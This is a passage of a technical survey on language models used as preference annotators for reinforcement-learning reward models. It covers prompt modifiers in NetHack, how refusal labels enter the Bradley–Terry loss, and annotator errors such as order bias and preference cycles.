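If the modifier controls what the annotator prefers, changing it should change what the agent does. Klissarov and colleagues wrote three modifiers, each with a behaviour to prefer and others never to prefer, and trained agents on the resulting labels. The table compares each agent with a baseline agent whose labels came from the zero-knowledge prompt. Figures are averages over five random seeds, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

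| Agent | Prefer | Never prefer | Measure | Change from baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Maximising gold | Raising the score in other ways, going down | Gold collected | +106% | 64% to 157% |
| Descender | Going down as much as possible | Maximising the score, collecting gold | Dungeon level reached | +17% | 9% to 26% |
| Monster Slayer | Engaging in combat | Collecting gold, going down | Monsters killed | +150% | 140% to 161% |

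None of the intervals includes zero, so the modifier clearly affects behaviour. The effect on descending is much smaller than the other two, possibly because each new level brings stronger monsters and a greater risk of dying, whereas an agent can double its gold or kills by doing more of something easy on the first few levels.

The lead could be smaller over an agent trained with the default modifier, which already mentions gold, stairs and monsters. The results also cover only the behaviour that each modifier was meant to increase, so they don't test the "never prefer" half of the instruction. They don't show whether the Gold Collector gave up fighting or the Monster Slayer left gold on the floor.

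An experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives better evidence on that half. They used two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold, and measured each agent's gold and kills. For comparison, they built a simpler reward without a language model. It represents each word by a list of numbers, adds up the lists separately for the caption and the goal, and rewards the agent when the two totals are similar. With this reward, the two goals produced almost identical agents. This is unsurprising because both goals mention gold and monsters, and the totals don't preserve which one the word "never" applies to.

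With a language model as annotator, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat. In this experiment, Zheng and colleagues used labels for single captions and changed the worked examples in the prompt to suit each goal. For instance, the gold prompt lists the sound of someone counting money as a helpful message, while the combat prompt lists it as unhelpful. Some of the difference between the agents may therefore come from the examples and not from the sentence that states the goal.

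The prompt's wording may also set how strong a priority is. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained an agent to control the traffic lights at one simulated crossroads with equal traffic from all four directions. Their annotator, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano model, compared text descriptions of short stretches of traffic. When the prompt called for balance, throughput was almost equal in the two directions. When it gave priority to north–south traffic because of buses, the north–south share rose to 58 per cent. The share reached 77 per cent when the instruction was to ensure high north–south throughput because there might be emergency vehicles.

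The order of these results makes sense, but the words "buses" and "emergency vehicles" do not determine the exact shares of 58 and 77 per cent. A traffic engineer who wanted a share of 65 per cent would have to try different wordings and train an agent with each. Zhao and colleagues present prompts as a way to avoid tuning numerical weights by hand, but reaching an exact target would probably require some tuning of the prompt instead.

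### What the modifiers did to the rewards

To see how the three NetHack modifiers changed the reward functions, Klissarov and colleagues ranked a held-out set of messages by reward. They then listed the messages that rose furthest from their rank under the zero-knowledge prompt. They compared ranks rather than raw rewards because reward functions can differ in scale.

For the Gold Collector, the list includes finding a few gold pieces, hearing someone count money, and "In what direction?", which the game prints when the player uses a command such as opening a door. Klissarov and colleagues interpret this last message as anticipation, since there might be gold behind the door. For the Descender, they suggest that the annotator took swapping places with the pet as a sign of moving quickly. These readings are reasonable, but Klissarov and colleagues did not test them against the annotator's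 written analyses.

Some other entries are harder to explain this way. "It's solid stone." rose for the Gold Collector and "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." rose for the Descender, though neither message has much to do with the stated behaviour. One possible reason is that ranks are relative. If the annotator follows the instruction never to prefer combat, combat messages fall and neutral messages move up, even if the annotator doesn't like the neutral ones. Noise in the labels could also have raised them. In either case, a high rank doesn't prove that the annotator thought a message was good.

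The Monster Slayer's list is more consistent, since every message on it relates to fighting. It includes hitting a newt, missing a newt and being bitten by a jackal, so the agent can earn reward for a fight that is going badly. It also includes "Really attack the little dog?", which the game displays when the player is about to attack their own pet. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that the new reward function begins to encourage attacking the pet, which was among the least preferred events under the default prompt. They attribute this to a modifier that calls for combat whatever the target.

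A label in favour of attacking the dog follows the prompt correctly, because attacking a dog is combat and the modifier makes no exception for pets. Most people would take that exception for granted. Adding a clause about pets might fix this particular problem, but someone has to notice the omission first, and the researchers found it by reading through the preferred messages. They report the change in ranking but not how often the Monster Slayer killed its pet.

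### What later prompts have kept

Some later systems reuse Motif's prompt almost unchanged. For the version of ONI that compares pairs, Zheng and colleagues used the same system and pair prompts, with a smaller, newer Llama model at the same temperature of 0.1. Their prompt for single captions still asks the model to recall the game's goal and give an analysis before its verdict, but adds four worked examples. It also explains that "helpful" means helpful for solving the game, not informative to the player. Without this, a model might well call "That door is closed." helpful because it tells the player something. The model must answer in marked fields for knowledge, analysis and label, which makes the label easier to find.

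The traffic prompt used by Zhao and colleagues has a similar outline. It tells the model to act as a supervisor of traffic flow, lists the objectives and states an overall goal. The model summarises each stretch of traffic, assesses it against the goal, compares the two stretches, and then returns 1, 2 or 0. A 0 means that the model is unsure or sees no difference. The prompt has no step for recalling general knowledge about traffic, perhaps because the descriptions already contain the relevant numbers, including how many vehicles passed and how much carbon they emitted.

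Zhao and colleagues report that about 20,000 annotations used 1 to 2 million tokens in total and cost 10 to 20 US cents. That is only 50 to 100 tokens per annotation, which seems too few even for the two traffic descriptions, let alone the model's written analysis. The true cost was probably several times higher, but still small compared with paying people for 20,000 judgements.

Prompts for images also state the goal. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the annotator receives two images and a description of the goal, and a program extracts the label from its written answer. To get more accurate labels for a simulated kitchen, where the images are harder to interpret, the researchers added a system prompt describing the task.

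An annotator can do badly even when the prompt states the goal clearly. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), the annotator had to compare two paths through a small grid, each written as a list of positions. The prompt named the goal position, and the better path was the one that spent more steps there. Four versions of the open Qwen2.5 model, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, did badly, mainly because they could not count how often the goal appeared in each list.

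OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received the same prompt as the smaller models, could write a short Python program to do the counting, and labelled all 100 test pairs correctly. With only 100 pairs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The test introduced the stronger model and the counting program together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But because the prompt was the same, the smaller models' poor labels did not come from an unclear statement of the goal.

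## What the option to prefer neither caption does

Motif's prompt lets the annotator answer None if it can't tell which caption is better, and the method records this answer as ∅. The reward model receives only this symbol, although an annotator can answer None for several reasons that call for different treatment in training.

### What a refusal can mean

Two captions can be equally good. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" both report the death of a weak monster, and a player who wants a high score has little reason to prefer one to the other. Both captions can also be too uninformative to support a preference. In other pairs, each caption is better in a different respect and the stated behaviour doesn't determine which matters more, so the two are incomparable. Finally, one caption may be better, but the annotator can't tell which because it can't interpret a message or because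 a caption omits the deciding fact.

Klissarov and colleagues print one refusal in full. Llama 2 had to compare an empty caption with "It's solid stone.", which NetHack displays when the hero bumps into a wall. The model wrote that the empty caption gives no information. It misread the other as saying that the hero is standing on a stone floor, and found no sign of progress in that either. It wrote that it was hard to tell which caption was more likely to lead to progress, and answered None. It added that details of the hero's surroundings, inventory and dungeon level would have been more helpful.

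That answer combines two of the reasons, that the captions are uninformative and that it is unclear which is better. In their comment on the example, the researchers add a third, that the two messages are equally unhelpful, while in their general account of the method they say that the annotator may refuse when it is uncertain. The reason hardly matters for this pair, because neither caption reports an achievement and it is sensible to give them similar rewards.

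The option to prefer neither caption matters more for "You descend the stairs." and "You find a hidden door.", the pair in which the better caption depends on the hero's health. If an annotator chooses neither because that information is missing, its answer reflects uncertainty rather than a judgment that the two events are equally good. A player who could see the whole screen would usually have a clear preference.

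Prompts can narrow the meaning of a refusal in different ways. Motif's default prompt offers None without a condition, but the reworded version reserves it for cases of high uncertainty. In ONI, Zheng and colleagues define ∅ as a judgement that the two observations are equivalent. Zhao and colleagues' traffic annotator returns 0 instead of ∅. They describe 0 as a lack of confidence in their account of the method, but their prompt tells the model to return 0 if it is not sure or if there is no difference.

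An annotator asked which caption is more likely to lead to progress may also answer None when both captions are bad. Neither "You kick the kitten." nor "You collapse under your load." suggests progress, so None is a natural answer, even if the annotator would call one worse when asked directly.

### How the loss treats a refusal

Motif trains its reward model by minimising one loss for all three labels:

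L = −E[ 1[y = 1] log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) + 1[y = 2] log P(o₂ ≻ o₁) + 1[y = ∅] log √(P(o₁ ≻ o₂) · P(o₂ ≻ o₁)) ]

Here y is the label and E is the average over all labelled pairs. Each factor 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so only one of the three terms counts for any given pair. P is the Bradley–Terry probability, so P(o₂ ≻ o₁) = 1 − P(o₁ ≻ o₂).

The square root in the last term looks odd, but the logarithm of √(ab) is half the logarithm of a plus half the logarithm of b. If p stands for P(o₁ ≻ o₂), the penalty for a refusal is −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is the average of the penalties for the two decisive labels. Zheng and colleagues write the halves out explicitly and point out that this amounts to a target of one half for each side. All three labels then fit a single formula with a target t, which is 1 for the first caption, 0 for the second and ½ for a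 refusal:

penalty = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

How a refusal changes the rewards depends on the gradient, which is the rate at which the penalty changes as the reward gap grows. Let Δ be the gap r(o₁) − r(o₂). Since p is the logistic function of Δ, its derivative is p(1 − p). The derivative of the penalty is therefore −t(1 − p) + (1 − t)p, or p − t. Training moves the gap opposite to the gradient. The table uses the earlier example of a key and a wall, whose gap of 2 gives p = 0.88.

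| Label | Target | Penalty | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the key) | 1 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| ∅ | ½ | 1.13 | +0.38 |
| 2 (the wall) | 0 | 2.13 | +0.88 |

For a refusal, the gradient is p − ½. It is positive when the first observation has the higher reward and negative when the second does, so training shrinks the gap in both cases and stops only when the rewards are equal. The gradient's magnitude never exceeds ½, however large the gap, while a decisive label that contradicts a large gap produces a gradient with magnitude close to 1.

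The penalty for a refusal has a minimum of ln 2, or about 0.69, at a gap of 0. A dataset with many refusals will therefore have a higher training loss than one with few, even if the reward model fits both perfectly, so comparing the raw losses of two prompts would be misleading.

If the annotator refuses to choose every time it meets a particular caption, each refusal moves that caption's value closer to the value of the caption it was paired with, so it ends up somewhere in the middle of the others. A caption that the annotator never understands would therefore get a middling reward. It would not get a reward of zero, because the zero point of the Bradley–Terry model is arbitrary.

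In Motif, identical captions always get the same reward, so the ∅ label automatically assigned to them produces no gradient. In the pairwise version of ONI, the reward model can give two blank messages different rewards in different game states. If the annotator labels such a pair ∅, as it should, training pulls the two rewards together.

ONI's list of captions with duplicates supplies many such pairs, while its list without duplicates supplies almost none. This could be another reason why agents trained with the deduplicated list failed to learn, though Zheng and colleagues did not test it.

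### Keeping refusals or discarding them

A simpler way to handle ∅ is to drop the pair. The systems that offer the option disagree about this:

| Source | Answers other than a preference | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Equally good | Kept, half to each side |
| | Unable to compare | Discarded |
| Klissarov and colleagues | None | Kept, half to each side |
| Zheng and colleagues | Equivalent | Kept, half to each side |
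| Chen and colleagues | ∅ | Discarded |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not sure, or no difference | Discarded |

Suppose an annotator answers 1 in 60 per cent of queries, ∅ in 30 per cent and 2 in 10 per cent. A group of similar captions that the network scores almost alike could easily produce this mix, but repeating a single query at Motif's low temperature rarely would.

If the method keeps the refusals, half of them count for each caption, so the best-fitting p is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75 and the reward gap is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. If it discards them, 60 of the remaining 70 labels favour the first caption, so p is 0.857 and the gap is ln 6, or 1.79. The first caption ranks higher either way, but discarding the refusals makes the gap about 63% larger.

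The annotator answers 1 with probability 0.60, which differs from both values of p. The Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes, so the reward model never predicts refusals. Discarding refusals gives an estimate of how the annotator answers when it chooses a caption, while keeping them mixes those choices with the assumption that every refusal means the captions are equal.

Keeping or discarding refusals can change how captions rank. Suppose the annotator compares each of two captions with a blank message. It prefers "You see here a tin." in 30 per cent of queries, refuses in 70 per cent and never prefers the blank. It prefers "You hit the gnome lord!" in 70 per cent, refuses in 10 per cent and prefers the blank in 20 per cent, perhaps because a fight is dangerous. With refusals kept, the tin's gap over the blank is 0.62 and the hit's is 1.10. With refusals discarded, the hit's gap is 1.25,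 but the tin has won every remaining comparison, so no finite gap is large enough to fit its labels perfectly. The tin would then rank above the hit because the data no longer include the 70 per cent of queries in which the annotator preferred neither the tin nor the blank.

Keeping refusals also causes errors when they come from uncertainty. If the annotator understands an important message in only 20 per cent of queries, prefers it every time it does, and refuses otherwise, p is 0.60 and the gap is only 0.41, so the reward model would score an important event only slightly above nothing. Similarly, if the annotator always refuses to compare the stairs with the hidden door because it has no information about the hero's health, it avoids a mistaken label, but the loss still wrongly treats the two as equal. Correct labels produced a gap of about 2.2 in the earlier example.

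Whether to keep a refusal to choose depends on the reason for it. An annotator who calls two captions equally good provides evidence about the difference in quality between them, which can be recorded as half a label for each. One who doesn't know which is better provides much less evidence, or none. Christiano and colleagues gave their human annotators a separate answer for each case and treated the answers differently, which seems most sensible. A language model could have the same two options with almost no extra effort, but it would have to be able to distinguish not knowing from judging the captions equal.

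Christiano and colleagues also ran tests with a synthetic annotator that preferred whichever clip earned more game reward. In Atari games with sparse rewards, both clips often earned nothing, and the annotator reported indifference. They write that such ties still provide significant information as long as they are not too common, and that using clips instead of individual states kept ties from becoming a large majority. Motif and ONI compare individual observations, most of which have no message in NetHack, so it is harder to keep ties from becoming too common there.

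The case for discarding is strongest where captions are often incomparable, as in the traffic study by Zhao and colleagues. They argue that when objectives conflict, an annotator's preferences depend on how it implicitly weighs them. If the weights vary between comparisons, ties and contradictory labels become more common. They try to make the weighing explicit by having the model first assess how well each stretch of traffic meets every objective and how well it balances them. The model then compares two stretches using both these assessments and the original descriptions.

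Some pairs remain difficult even with these steps. In one published description, 4 vehicles pass through the junction in five seconds and the traffic emits 381.5 grams of carbon. Suppose that in the other stretch, 5 vehicles pass and the traffic emits 450 grams. The stated goal is to improve the environmental impact while preserving throughput or reducing it only marginally. The first stretch has lower emissions but a fifth less throughput, and the goal doesn't define a marginal reduction. An annotator could reasonably return 0.

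Zhao and colleagues exclude pairs labelled 0 to make reward learning more robust, and their loss has terms only for labels 1 and 2. Excluding these pairs makes sense when 0 means "not confident", but less sense when it means "no difference", because it leaves a correct judgement that two stretches of traffic are equally good out of the reward model's training data.

Discarding pairs could also waste queries because of how the system chooses them. Every 5,000 steps, it draws 5,120 random pairs, and three reward models each predict which side is preferred. The system sends the annotator the 1,024 pairs on which the predictions differ most. If the annotator returns 0 for a pair, the system drops it and the models don't learn to agree on it, so the system may well choose similar pairs again. If the system instead kept the pair and gave each side half a label, all three models would move towards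 predicting equal rewards for the two sides, and their disagreement would shrink.

There is some evidence that choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty produces more ties. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark in which simulated annotators judge clips of simulated robots by a known true reward. In one test, the annotator called two clips equal if their true rewards were close. Methods that chose uncertain pairs received more "equal" labels than other methods, yet they trained better agents for a four-legged walking robot. Lee and colleagues expect that uncertain pairs are more informative. A high share of ties therefore does not necessarily mean the sample is bad, at least when the method keeps the ties.

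Chen and colleagues probably lose less by discarding refusals in C2T, since their high-contrast pairs should produce fewer of them. The ablations in the paper's main text don't compare the two treatments.

### Whether refusals reduce noise

Klissarov and colleagues claim that letting the annotator prefer neither caption when it is uncertain reduces the noise from mistaken annotations and helps to normalise the reward function. The claim about noise is plausible, but it depends on what the annotator would have answered if forced to choose.

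Suppose the language model, if forced to choose, would pick 1 or 2 with equal probability. The penalty would be −log p half the time and −log(1 − p) the other half, so the expected penalty equals the penalty for a refusal. With enough pairs, coin flips and refusals would produce the same reward model, but coin flips add variance. If p is ½, each coin flip pushes the gap between the two rewards up or down with a strength of ½, while each refusal leaves the gap unchanged.

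Ten coin flips split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about one time in three, which would create a gap of 0.85 or more between two captions that deserve the same reward. With a thousand flips, the spurious gap would usually stay below about 0.12. Refusals therefore help most with rare captions, because their errors have few chances to cancel out.

The reduction in variance may not matter much to Motif's overall performance. Agents did almost as well with around 100,000 pairs as with 500,000, although using a fifth of the data should more than double the random error in the fitted rewards. But the smaller datasets still contained refusals, so this result doesn't show how Motif would perform if coin flips replaced them.

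The benefit may be larger if forced choices would be biased. Suppose the annotator favoured longer messages and chose "It's solid stone." over a blank message in 80 per cent of forced choices. The reward gap would then be ln 4, or about 1.4, in favour of walking into walls. Collecting more labels would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. A refusal removes it by setting the target to one half. At Motif's low temperature, forced choices on close pairs would probably be more like this example than like random choices.

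Refusals can also introduce bias. If the annotator would have chosen correctly in 70 per cent of the cases where it refuses, forcing a choice would produce a gap of 0.85 in the right direction, whereas keeping the refusals produces a gap of 0. The option improves the labels only if the annotator uses it mainly for pairs where its choice would have been arbitrary or wrong.

Klissarov and colleagues support their claim by citing *B-Pref*, in which Lee and colleagues test something slightly different. They start with an annotator that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, then change one aspect of its behaviour at a time. The "Equal" annotator gives half a label to each clip if their total rewards differ by less than a set threshold. The "Skip" annotator discards the pair if both totals are below a threshold, to represent a person who sees the desired behaviour in neither clip.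 On hard tasks such as four-legged walking, both versions were more useful than the annotator that always chose a clip.

These tests are good evidence that an annotator doesn't have to choose every time. However, the simulated annotator could always identify the better clip, so its refusals replaced correct labels rather than preventing mistakes. Lee and colleagues tested wrong labels with different annotators and did not combine those errors with refusals.

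The "Equal" annotator probably succeeds because a forced choice hides how much better one clip is than the other. Even an annotator that never errs gives the same label whether one clip is barely better or far better, and the reward model then tends to exaggerate small differences. An "Equal" answer corrects this bias by giving each clip half a label.

*B-Pref* doesn't settle whether to keep or discard refusals either. One of its annotators refuses when the two clips are similar and the other when both are poor, so the results don't compare keeping and discarding the same refusals. Lee and colleagues also describe the skipped pairs as showing similar behaviours, but their procedure skips pairs with low reward, however much the two clips differ.

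Motif's experiments don't test the claim. The ablations vary how strongly repeated messages lose their reward, the threshold below which rewards become zero, and the weight of the task reward, but none removes the option to prefer neither caption. Part of the missing test could be done with the published labels, without new queries, by training three reward models and comparing the resulting agents. One model would keep the ∅ labels, one would discard them, and one would replace them with coin flips. Testing real forced choices would require new annotations, because a ∅ label doesn't record which caption the annotator would have picked.

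### Whether refusals help to normalise the reward

Klissarov and colleagues don't explain how a refusal helps normalise the reward function. The main text of *B-Pref* doesn't discuss this use of equal labels, and its reward models already have bounded outputs. Two effects of the loss could justify the claim.

Refusals can keep reward gaps finite. If one caption wins every comparison with another, the penalty keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, so only the end of training or some other constraint limits the gap. If the annotator instead refuses one query in ten and chooses the same caption in the other nine, the penalty is lowest at p = 0.95, where the gap is ln 19, or about 2.9.

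Refusing to choose between uninformative captions, such as blank messages and walls, can also bring their values closer together. This helps when Motif later removes the lower half of the rewards, because if neutral messages had widely scattered values, some would end up well above the cutoff and the agent would be rewarded for them.

Neither effect strictly requires refusals. Before Motif gives the reward to the agent, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If refusals shrank every gap by the same factor, that division would undo the change.

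In practice, refusals shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. If the annotator refuses in 30 per cent of queries for every pair, gaps that would be 0.41 and 4.60 with refusals discarded become 0.28 and 1.68 with refusals kept, so the larger gap is about 6 times the smaller instead of 11 times. This makes extreme rewards less extreme, but a good annotator would rarely refuse when one caption is so much better.

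C2T controls the scale of the reward another way. Chen and colleagues discard refusals but add two penalties to the loss. One is for large network weights, which discourages very large gaps in reward, and the other is for an average reward far from zero, which fixes the zero point. A method can therefore normalise its reward without half labels, though they may still help to identify which captions are neutral.

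### Whether annotators refuse when they should

The simulated annotators in *B-Pref* use exact numerical thresholds to decide when to refuse to choose. A language model has no such thresholds, so how similar two captions must be, or how much doubt is enough, before it answers None depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. Motif's reworded prompt states a stricter condition for None, but its effect can't be isolated using the agents' results.

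Klissarov and colleagues don't report how often the annotator answered None. Their printed example shows that Llama 2 could give that answer on a suitable pair, but the lists of messages with the highest and lowest rewards give some indirect evidence that it did not do so consistently.

"It's a wall." is among the most preferred messages under the default prompt, alongside messages about opening doors and killing monsters. It carries about as little information about progress as "It's solid stone." If the annotator had chosen neither caption when comparing it with other uninformative ones, and had chosen informative captions over it, the message should have ranked well below the top.

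The message "Everything looks SO boring now." is at the low end of the ranking. NetHack displays it when the hero stops hallucinating, which is usually a recovery. An annotator that didn't recognise the message should have preferred neither caption, which would have given the message a middling value. Its low rank suggests that the annotator took the words at face value and preferred the other caption.

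The reward model could have produced either ranking by generalising from similar text, so the lists don't prove that the annotator didn't choose ∅. Anyone can check this directly by counting how many of the published pairs that contain these two messages are labelled ∅.

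## How annotations go wrong and how often

A label is mistaken when it contradicts the preference implied by the behaviour stated in the prompt. For example, if the prompt calls for a high score, a label that favours "Thump!" over "You kill the newt!" is mistaken. Many labels are harder to judge because NetHack does not provide a correct ranking of its messages, and the task reward is a poor substitute for one.

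### Disagreeing with the task reward

Preferring the key to the wall would count as an error if judged by the maze's task reward, which is 0 for both events. Yet this label helps the agent because it takes later steps into account, which the reward for a single step doesn't.

In their 2024 comparison of ways to use language models, Klissarov and colleagues tested whether annotators' labels generally reflect future reward. They compared the reward learned from the labels with the agent's value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state under the agent's current policy. The learned reward correlated more strongly with value functions from late in training, when the agent played well, than with early ones. The task reward correlated less strongly with these value functions than the learned reward did. For the word game Wordle, they wrote a near-optimal player in code,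 estimated its value function from simulated games, and found that it correlated almost perfectly with the learned reward. So some disagreements with the task reward occur because the labels better reflect future reward. But a high correlation over many states can still hide frequent mistakes in comparing states of similar value.

Sometimes even the stated behaviour doesn't determine which observation is better. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* describes a case with simulated robot arms, where one image may show better control of an object while the other shows the object closer to its goal. The right label depends on which matters more. To check the annotator, the researchers computed reference labels from the true distances, looking first at whether the object's position had improved. An annotator that gave more weight to the grip would be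 marked wrong for a preference that many people would share.

### Missing knowledge and invented events

Common sense is enough to judge the caption "You kill the newt!", but judging "Everything looks SO boring now." takes knowledge of NetHack. FLAN-T5 XXL described the game as a first-person shooter, so its label for the second caption would have been a guess. Klissarov and colleagues asked it only about the game, so its answer doesn't show how many labels it would have got wrong.

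In the 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on preferences from PaliGemma, a small Google model that reads images. The arm succeeded in only 15 per cent of attempts at the "sweep-into" task. They then measured how well PaliGemma predicted captions of images from the task and found a perplexity of 16.03, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely tokens at every step. When they trained PaliGemma further on image captions written by GPT-4o, as few as about 100 captions raised the arm's success rate considerably. Those captions contained no preferences, so the improvement probably came from PaliGemma interpreting the images more accurately.

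An annotator can also make things up, as Klissarov and colleagues saw Llama 2 do under some versions of Motif's prompt. In the staircase answer, by contrast, the model misread words that were there. Since the verdict depends on the written analysis, an invented event can decide the label. For example, a model that responds to a blank caption by writing that the hero is exploring a new room may then prefer the blank caption to almost any other.

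### Failed computation and agreement with a known reward

The simplest way to find mistakes is to have the annotator label pairs from an environment whose reward is known, then count how often its labels agree with that reward. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* did this with a ten-by-ten grid in which an agent earns 1 for every step it spends on a goal square.

The prompt left little to the annotator's judgment. If both paths reached the goal, the annotator was supposed to choose the one with the higher reward. If only one did, it was supposed to choose that one, and if neither did, the one more likely to score if the game went on, such as the one that ended nearer the goal. It could also answer that both were equally good. The annotator needed no knowledge beyond the prompt, but it had to count how often each path was at the goal. In the published example, each path has 100 positions,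 and the goal appears 68 times in one and 71 times in the other. Overlooking four of the 71 visits would be enough to reverse the label.

GPT-4.1 got 100 out of 100 labels right. The Qwen2.5 models miscounted, but the paper gives no accuracy figure for them. Their failure shows that a model can have the exact criterion for the better path and still return the wrong label because it can't carry out the comparison. This kind of mistake should be rarer in NetHack, where most messages require no arithmetic. It matters more for the traffic captions, which are full of numbers.

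Even this clean test is ambiguous when neither path reaches the goal. The true reward is then 0 for both, so they are tied, but the prompt tells the annotator to pick the path that ends nearer the goal. An annotator that followed the prompt would therefore disagree with the reward. Perfect agreement suggests that the 100 pairs included no such case, or that the researchers scored those cases differently.

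Measured accuracy also depends on the mix of pairs. If an annotator is right on 99 per cent of pairs with a large difference and 60 per cent of pairs with a small one, its accuracy is 95 per cent when nine pairs in ten have a large difference, and 80 per cent when only half do. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of the pairs. The bigger limitation is that people usually use a language model because they have no good reward to compare it with, so they have to judge its accuracy on the task they care about from its accuracy on a grid or a simulated robot.

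The AUC of 0.78 in C2T and the 50.2 per cent in the test of Motif without a stated task, both given earlier, measure how well a reward model predicted the annotator's labels, not how accurate those labels were. A reward model could learn to predict the labels perfectly even if the annotator always preferred the worse caption.

### Length

Klissarov and colleagues warn that the annotator's bias towards longer messages might make the reward worse. They don't quantify the bias, and it isn't obvious from their lists of the highest- and lowest-ranked messages. The 22 messages at the top average about 29 characters and the 16 at the bottom about 32. The bottom list includes short messages such as "Thump!" and "It hits!", but also the longest message on either list, a 76-character reprimand. If the bias is real, it probably decides pairs in the middle of the ranking, where the content gives the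 annotator little reason to prefer either message.

Some preference for longer captions would be reasonable, because NetHack often prints several events in one message, so a longer caption may report more progress. To test whether the model responds to length itself or to the progress reported, someone could pad a caption with words that add no information and see whether the label changes.

Particular words may also bias the annotator. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment with comparison problems in mathematics. Logically equivalent questions got different answers depending on whether they contained "more", "less" or "equal", and the answers tended to match the word used. Motif's default modifier mentions going down the stairs. This could be one reason Llama 2 labelled a staircase leading up as progress, though nobody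 has tested it.

### Order and the swap test

The label can also depend on which caption comes first. Researchers can test this by asking about the same pair twice, with the captions swapped the second time. Suppose the annotator receives "You kill the newt!" first and "You find a hidden door." second, and answers 1. If it answers 1 again after the swap, it has chosen the newt once and the door once, so one of the two labels is wrong whichever caption is better. If this happens with 20 per cent of pairs, at least 10 per cent of all the labels are wrong.

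The swap test needs a rule for ties when the annotator is allowed to give them. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chat responses, defines swap error as the percentage of verdicts (first, second or tie) that become inconsistent when the order is swapped. A change from a preference to a tie counts as an error, just like a reversal. The direction of the changes needs a separate measure, because an annotator that leans towards the first caption as often as the second can have a high swap error but no overall lean.

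The test closest to judging an agent's situation comes from *AgentLens* (2026), in which language models review coding agents' work step by step. The judge scores the second agent's advantage over the first, so swapping the agents should reverse the score's sign without changing its size. Two checks that swapped the order suggested that order effects were secondary, although *AgentLens* says the checks don't rule them out. Both checks used aggregate results, so shifts in opposite directions on different tasks would partly cancel.

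*AgentLens* gives a rough idea of how often judges make mistakes. It compared two agents from different model families, using one judge from each family. The judges picked different winners in 23 per cent of comparisons. In 18 per cent of all comparisons each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5 per cent each preferred the other agent. If every comparison has a right answer, one judge is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 11.5 per cent. The two agents were close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely. A judge can't favour its own family when comparing NetHack messages, because the game's programmers wrote them, but it could if a language model wrote the captions.

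The closest evidence on counts of individual reversals comes from ordinary text. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on pairs of summaries. The table shows the results for pairs where the verdict depended on the order of the summaries.

| Judge | Pairs affected | Chose the first both times | Chose the second both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
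| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The counts leave out pairs with a stable verdict, so they show the direction of the bias but not how often it occurs. All three judges leaned towards the second summary, and Haiku almost always did. Most of the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* also leaned towards the second version. Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the first, and only GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean in either of the benchmark's two conditions.

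Order can affect the label even when a model is able to tell which option is better. The survey reports that order bias is strongest when the options are close in quality, but *Tampered ML* (2026) also found it in models that could detect the difference. The models had to tell an original machine-learning paper from a copy with a planted flaw, and they often succeeded in only one order, usually when the original came first. Another language model then checked the explanations given in these cases. For the more capable models, over 86 per cent of the explanations had identified the flaw. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 92 per cent, although its order bias was among the most visible. Order therefore seems to affect whether a model notices or uses a difference that it is able to detect.

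Position bias varies with the model and the material, so these results don't show which position Llama 2 favored on NetHack captions, or how strongly. Motif's published labels could show both. The method draws both captions of a pair at random, so either is equally likely to come first, and an unbiased annotator should return 1 and 2 equally often. With 400,000 decisive labels, chance alone would rarely move the share of 1s more than 0.2 percentage points from 50. Common captions must also appear together many times in both orders, so the data already contain many swap tests.

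An annotator can pass a swap test and still be inaccurate. One that always picks the longer caption gives the same verdict in either order, and so does one that always refuses.

### Cycles among three captions

Suppose the annotator prefers "You find a hidden door." to "You kill the newt!", because a door opens new parts of the dungeon. It prefers killing the newt to "$ - 3 gold pieces.", because killing monsters brings experience. But it prefers the gold to the door, because gold raises the score at once. Each choice is defensible, but together they form a cycle.

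No reward function can reproduce these labels. As *REBEL* (2024) points out, the door would need a higher reward than the newt, the newt a higher reward than the gold, and the gold a higher reward than the door. With one label for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when all three rewards are equal. The three differences in reward around the cycle must add up to zero, so raising one to match its label lowers at least one other, and this increases the total penalty because lowering a difference adds more than raising it by the same amount removes.

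*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) also proves the converse. If preferences are transitive (a beats c whenever a beats b and b beats c), some reward function ranks every pair correctly. Searching the labels for cycles therefore tests whether they could have come from a reward function. If every pair has a clear winner, checking triples is enough, because any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three.

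The number of cycles also gives some information about random errors. Suppose the true order is a, b, c, and the annotator gets each pair wrong independently with probability e. A cycle appears if the annotator reverses only the comparison of a with c (probability e(1 − e)²) or only the other two (probability e²(1 − e)), so the total probability is e(1 − e). An error rate of 10 per cent produces cycles in 9 per cent of triples, and pure guessing produces them in 25 per cent. An error rate of 90 per cent also produces them in 9 per cent, because an annotator that reverses nearly every comparison usually gives a consistent order, with the items reversed.

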